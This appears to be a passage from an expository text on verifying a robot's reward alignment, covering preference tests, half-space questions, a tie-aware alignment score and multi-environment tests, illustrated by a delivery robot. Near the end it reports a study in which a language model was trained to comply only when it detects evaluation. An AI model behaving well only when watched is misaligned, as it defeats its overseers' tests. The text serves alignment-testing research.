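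Actions are the easiest thing to observe but the weakest evidence, because a robot may choose them with some randomness. A delivery robot that takes D on 2% of deliveries and B on the rest has a 67% chance of giving 20 right answers in a row. The tester needs 149 questions to bring this chance below 5%, and no number of questions brings it to zero. This robot loses only 0.007 per delivery on average, so a tester with a tolerance of 0.01 would want it to pass. If the robot could report its action probabilities, the tester could verify a finite task exactly by checking every state.

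Brown and colleagues propose three ways to choose the states for action questions. The first picks "critical" states, where the best action is much better than the average action. The second picks states along the trajectories that would be most useful for teaching the reward to a learner. The third picks one state for each non-redundant half-space.

In tests on random grids with misaligned robots, asking the robot for its weights or preferences produced no errors. The teaching trajectories were nearly as accurate but needed more questions. Testing one state per half-space needed fewer questions than the trajectories but let more misaligned robots pass. The number of critical states grew with grid size even when the reward became no more complex.

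### When the human cannot write down her reward

Most people can compare two outcomes but can't list their weights. For them, Brown and colleagues build the test from preferences:

1. An algorithm asks the human to compare trajectories and maintains a posterior over her weights.
2. The tester removes duplicate questions.
3. The tester removes comparisons where the difference in value, under the posterior mean weights, is less than ε, because a robot within the tolerance could get these wrong.
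4. The linear programme removes redundant questions.

The robot passes if it agrees with her on every remaining comparison.

In a driving simulation with a simulated human, the best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the simulated human had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little. But these are the best results across 51 values of ε, several numbers of answers and ten repetitions. The researchers counted a robot as aligned if it agreed with the simulated human on a much longer list of comparisons, so the experiment shows that a short test can replace a long one. It doesn't measure how much value the robots that passed would lose.

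In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, the best accuracy was 72%, on a set of rewards chosen to be about half aligned. They labelled a reward as aligned if its best trajectory looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it ignores states that a reasonable policy seldom reaches.

Tests built this way can be too strict because they may include comparisons between two bad options. A delivery robot with equal weights takes B and loses nothing, but it fails the question "A or C?" because it prefers A. That failure is useful if B might close, because the robot would then wrongly choose A.

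### The question about routes B and D

Brown and colleagues call shared linear features their biggest assumption. Its effect depends on whose list of features the tester uses.

If the tester's list of features includes clearance, a robot that lacks that feature is treated as having a clearance weight of zero. It fails the condition for "B or D?", so the tester discovers the problem.

If the tester uses the robot's own list, B and D have the same features and the condition becomes 0 > 0. No robot can satisfy this condition, and the paper's procedure deletes such all-zero conditions as trivial. Only the questions "B or A?" and "B or C?" remain. A robot with weights of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on battery answers both correctly and passes the exact test. It loses 0.175 per delivery on average if it breaks the tie between B and D at random, and 0.35 if it always picks D.

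When the tester builds the test from preferences, the question is unlikely to come up. The algorithm chooses comparisons whose answers distinguish between candidate weights, but every weighting of speed and battery predicts that the human is indifferent between B and D. If someone added the question by hand, the filter in step 3 would remove it for any ε above zero.

Yet she clearly prefers B, so her answer would reveal the gap. The tester should therefore treat an all-zero condition as a warning instead of deleting it.

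To find such questions, the tester has to choose pairs without relying on the robot's features, for example by having the human compare videos of the routes. Four routes make only six pairs, so she can compare them all. In a larger task where one pair in a hundred reveals the gap, the tester needs 299 randomly chosen questions for a 95% chance of finding it. Looking for pairs that have nearly the same features but look different on video is more efficient. The robot must also be able to answer "no preference", since a robot forced to choose would guess right half the time.

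Newer methods for choosing questions don't remove the need for this search. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs preference questions at features that earlier human input left unclear, but like the method of Merker and colleagues, it starts from a list of candidate features. If clearance isn't on the list, nothing in either method would lead it to compare B with D.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the pass or fail with a score that takes ties into account. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares the human's ranking of trajectories with the ranking under the robot's reward:

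(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, X is the number tied only under the robot's reward, and Y is the number tied only for the human. The score runs from −1 to 1. The robot without clearance scores 1 on "B or A?" and "B or C?". Adding "B or D?" lowers the score to 0.82, and using all six pairs lowers it to −0.18, because the robot also ranks both A and C below D.

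In one study, eleven people who work with reinforcement learning tried to pick reward functions that led to good policies, and access to the score raised their success rate by 41%. But the score does not bound the value loss. A robot with weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and one with weights (0.35, 0.05, 0.6) both score 0.67 on the six pairs, although the first loses nothing and the second loses 0.05. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which uses the score to filter candidate rewards for a racing game, acknowledges that no proof connects a better score with a policy that people prefer.

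### Testing for more than one environment

The guarantees above cover only the environment that the test describes. With equal weights, the delivery robot answers all three questions correctly and still takes the wrong route when B closes.

Brown and colleagues suggest combining the half-spaces from all the possible environments if the tester knows them in advance. With B closed, C is the best route, which adds the questions "C or A?" and "C or D?". A robot that prefers B to C and C to A must also prefer B to A, so "B or A?" becomes redundant, as does "B or D?" for the same reason. The test therefore still has three questions: "B or C?", "C or A?" and "C or D?".

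In this version, a tester who uses the robot's own feature list can also detect that a feature is missing. No robot whose only features are speed and battery can pass, because preferring B to C requires the two weights to add up to more than zero, while preferring C to D requires them to add up to less than zero.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that a second environment is necessary when it contains differences between trajectories' features that no combination of differences from the first can produce. Some wrong weights then agree with every answer the human could give in the first environment but not with all her answers in the second. One example is the true weights plus a large enough multiple of a direction that is perpendicular to every difference in the first environment but not to every difference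 in the second.

In the earlier carpet example, moving half of the weight from clearance to carpet does not change any answer in the first building. The robot therefore passes any test there but still takes the wrong route in the next building.

Larian and colleagues use the theorem to choose environments for teaching a robot. Their method first picks the environments that add the most new half-spaces, then picks the questions within them. In simulations with small grids, feedback from four to seven environments on average was enough for zero loss in ten unseen ones. The same amount of feedback, spread at random, left a substantial loss. A tester could choose environments this way too, because the half-spaces are the same, but the method requires shared features and error-free answers.

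Brown and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't require linear features or a list of environments. The tester must be able to build any environment and observe everything the robot would do in it. The test uses two environments, and in each the robot can, from every state, either stay there forever or take a lottery between the human's best and worst states. In the first environment, the chance of getting the best state is slightly too low for the human to accept the lottery, and in the second it is slightly higher than she requires. If the robot always stays put in the first environment and always takes the lottery in the second, it must value every state almost as she does. If the human's and robot's rewards both run from 0 to 1 and differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, the robot loses at most ε in any environment with the same states and rewards. γ should be the largest discount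 factor the robot will face.

For example, suppose the robot is on route A and can swap it for a lottery between B and D. The human values A as much as a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of D, so she would refuse the lottery if the chance of B were 59% and accept it if the chance were 61%. A robot whose features omit clearance values B and D at 0.68 each and A at 0.66, so it accepts both lotteries and fails the test. The tester can detect this failure without knowing which feature is missing.

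The paper counts this as two questions, but each answer is a complete policy, so with 1,000 states the tester has to check about 2,000 choices. The tester also has to place the robot in every state, including those where it would hurt someone, so this is realistic only in simulation. The simulator must also include whatever distinguishes B from D.

### When the robot's answers don't predict its behaviour

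A robot can have exactly the right weights and still lose value because it plans poorly. It would still pass a test of its weights, because the exact guarantees assume that it acts optimally on them. Questions about actions can reveal this problem, so they are worth including even when the robot can report its weights.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a system can detect signs of a test, its good behaviour in finitely many tests doesn't establish what it will do elsewhere. He demonstrates this by training a small language model to comply when the prompt makes clear that it is being evaluated.

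Another option is to infer the system's objective from its outputs instead of asking about it. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, do this for language models by comparing the outputs of a model trained to be less toxic with those of the original. They compute a posterior over reward weights and check whether it narrows as they add data. They then test the inferred reward by training the original model on it. In their main experiment, the model improved as much as it did with the true reward. However, the true reward came from a toxicity classifier instead of a person, and the inferred reward was a weighted sum of features from a fixed neural network. Such an audit can therefore miss a concern that those features don't capture, just as the delivery robot's tester can miss clearance.
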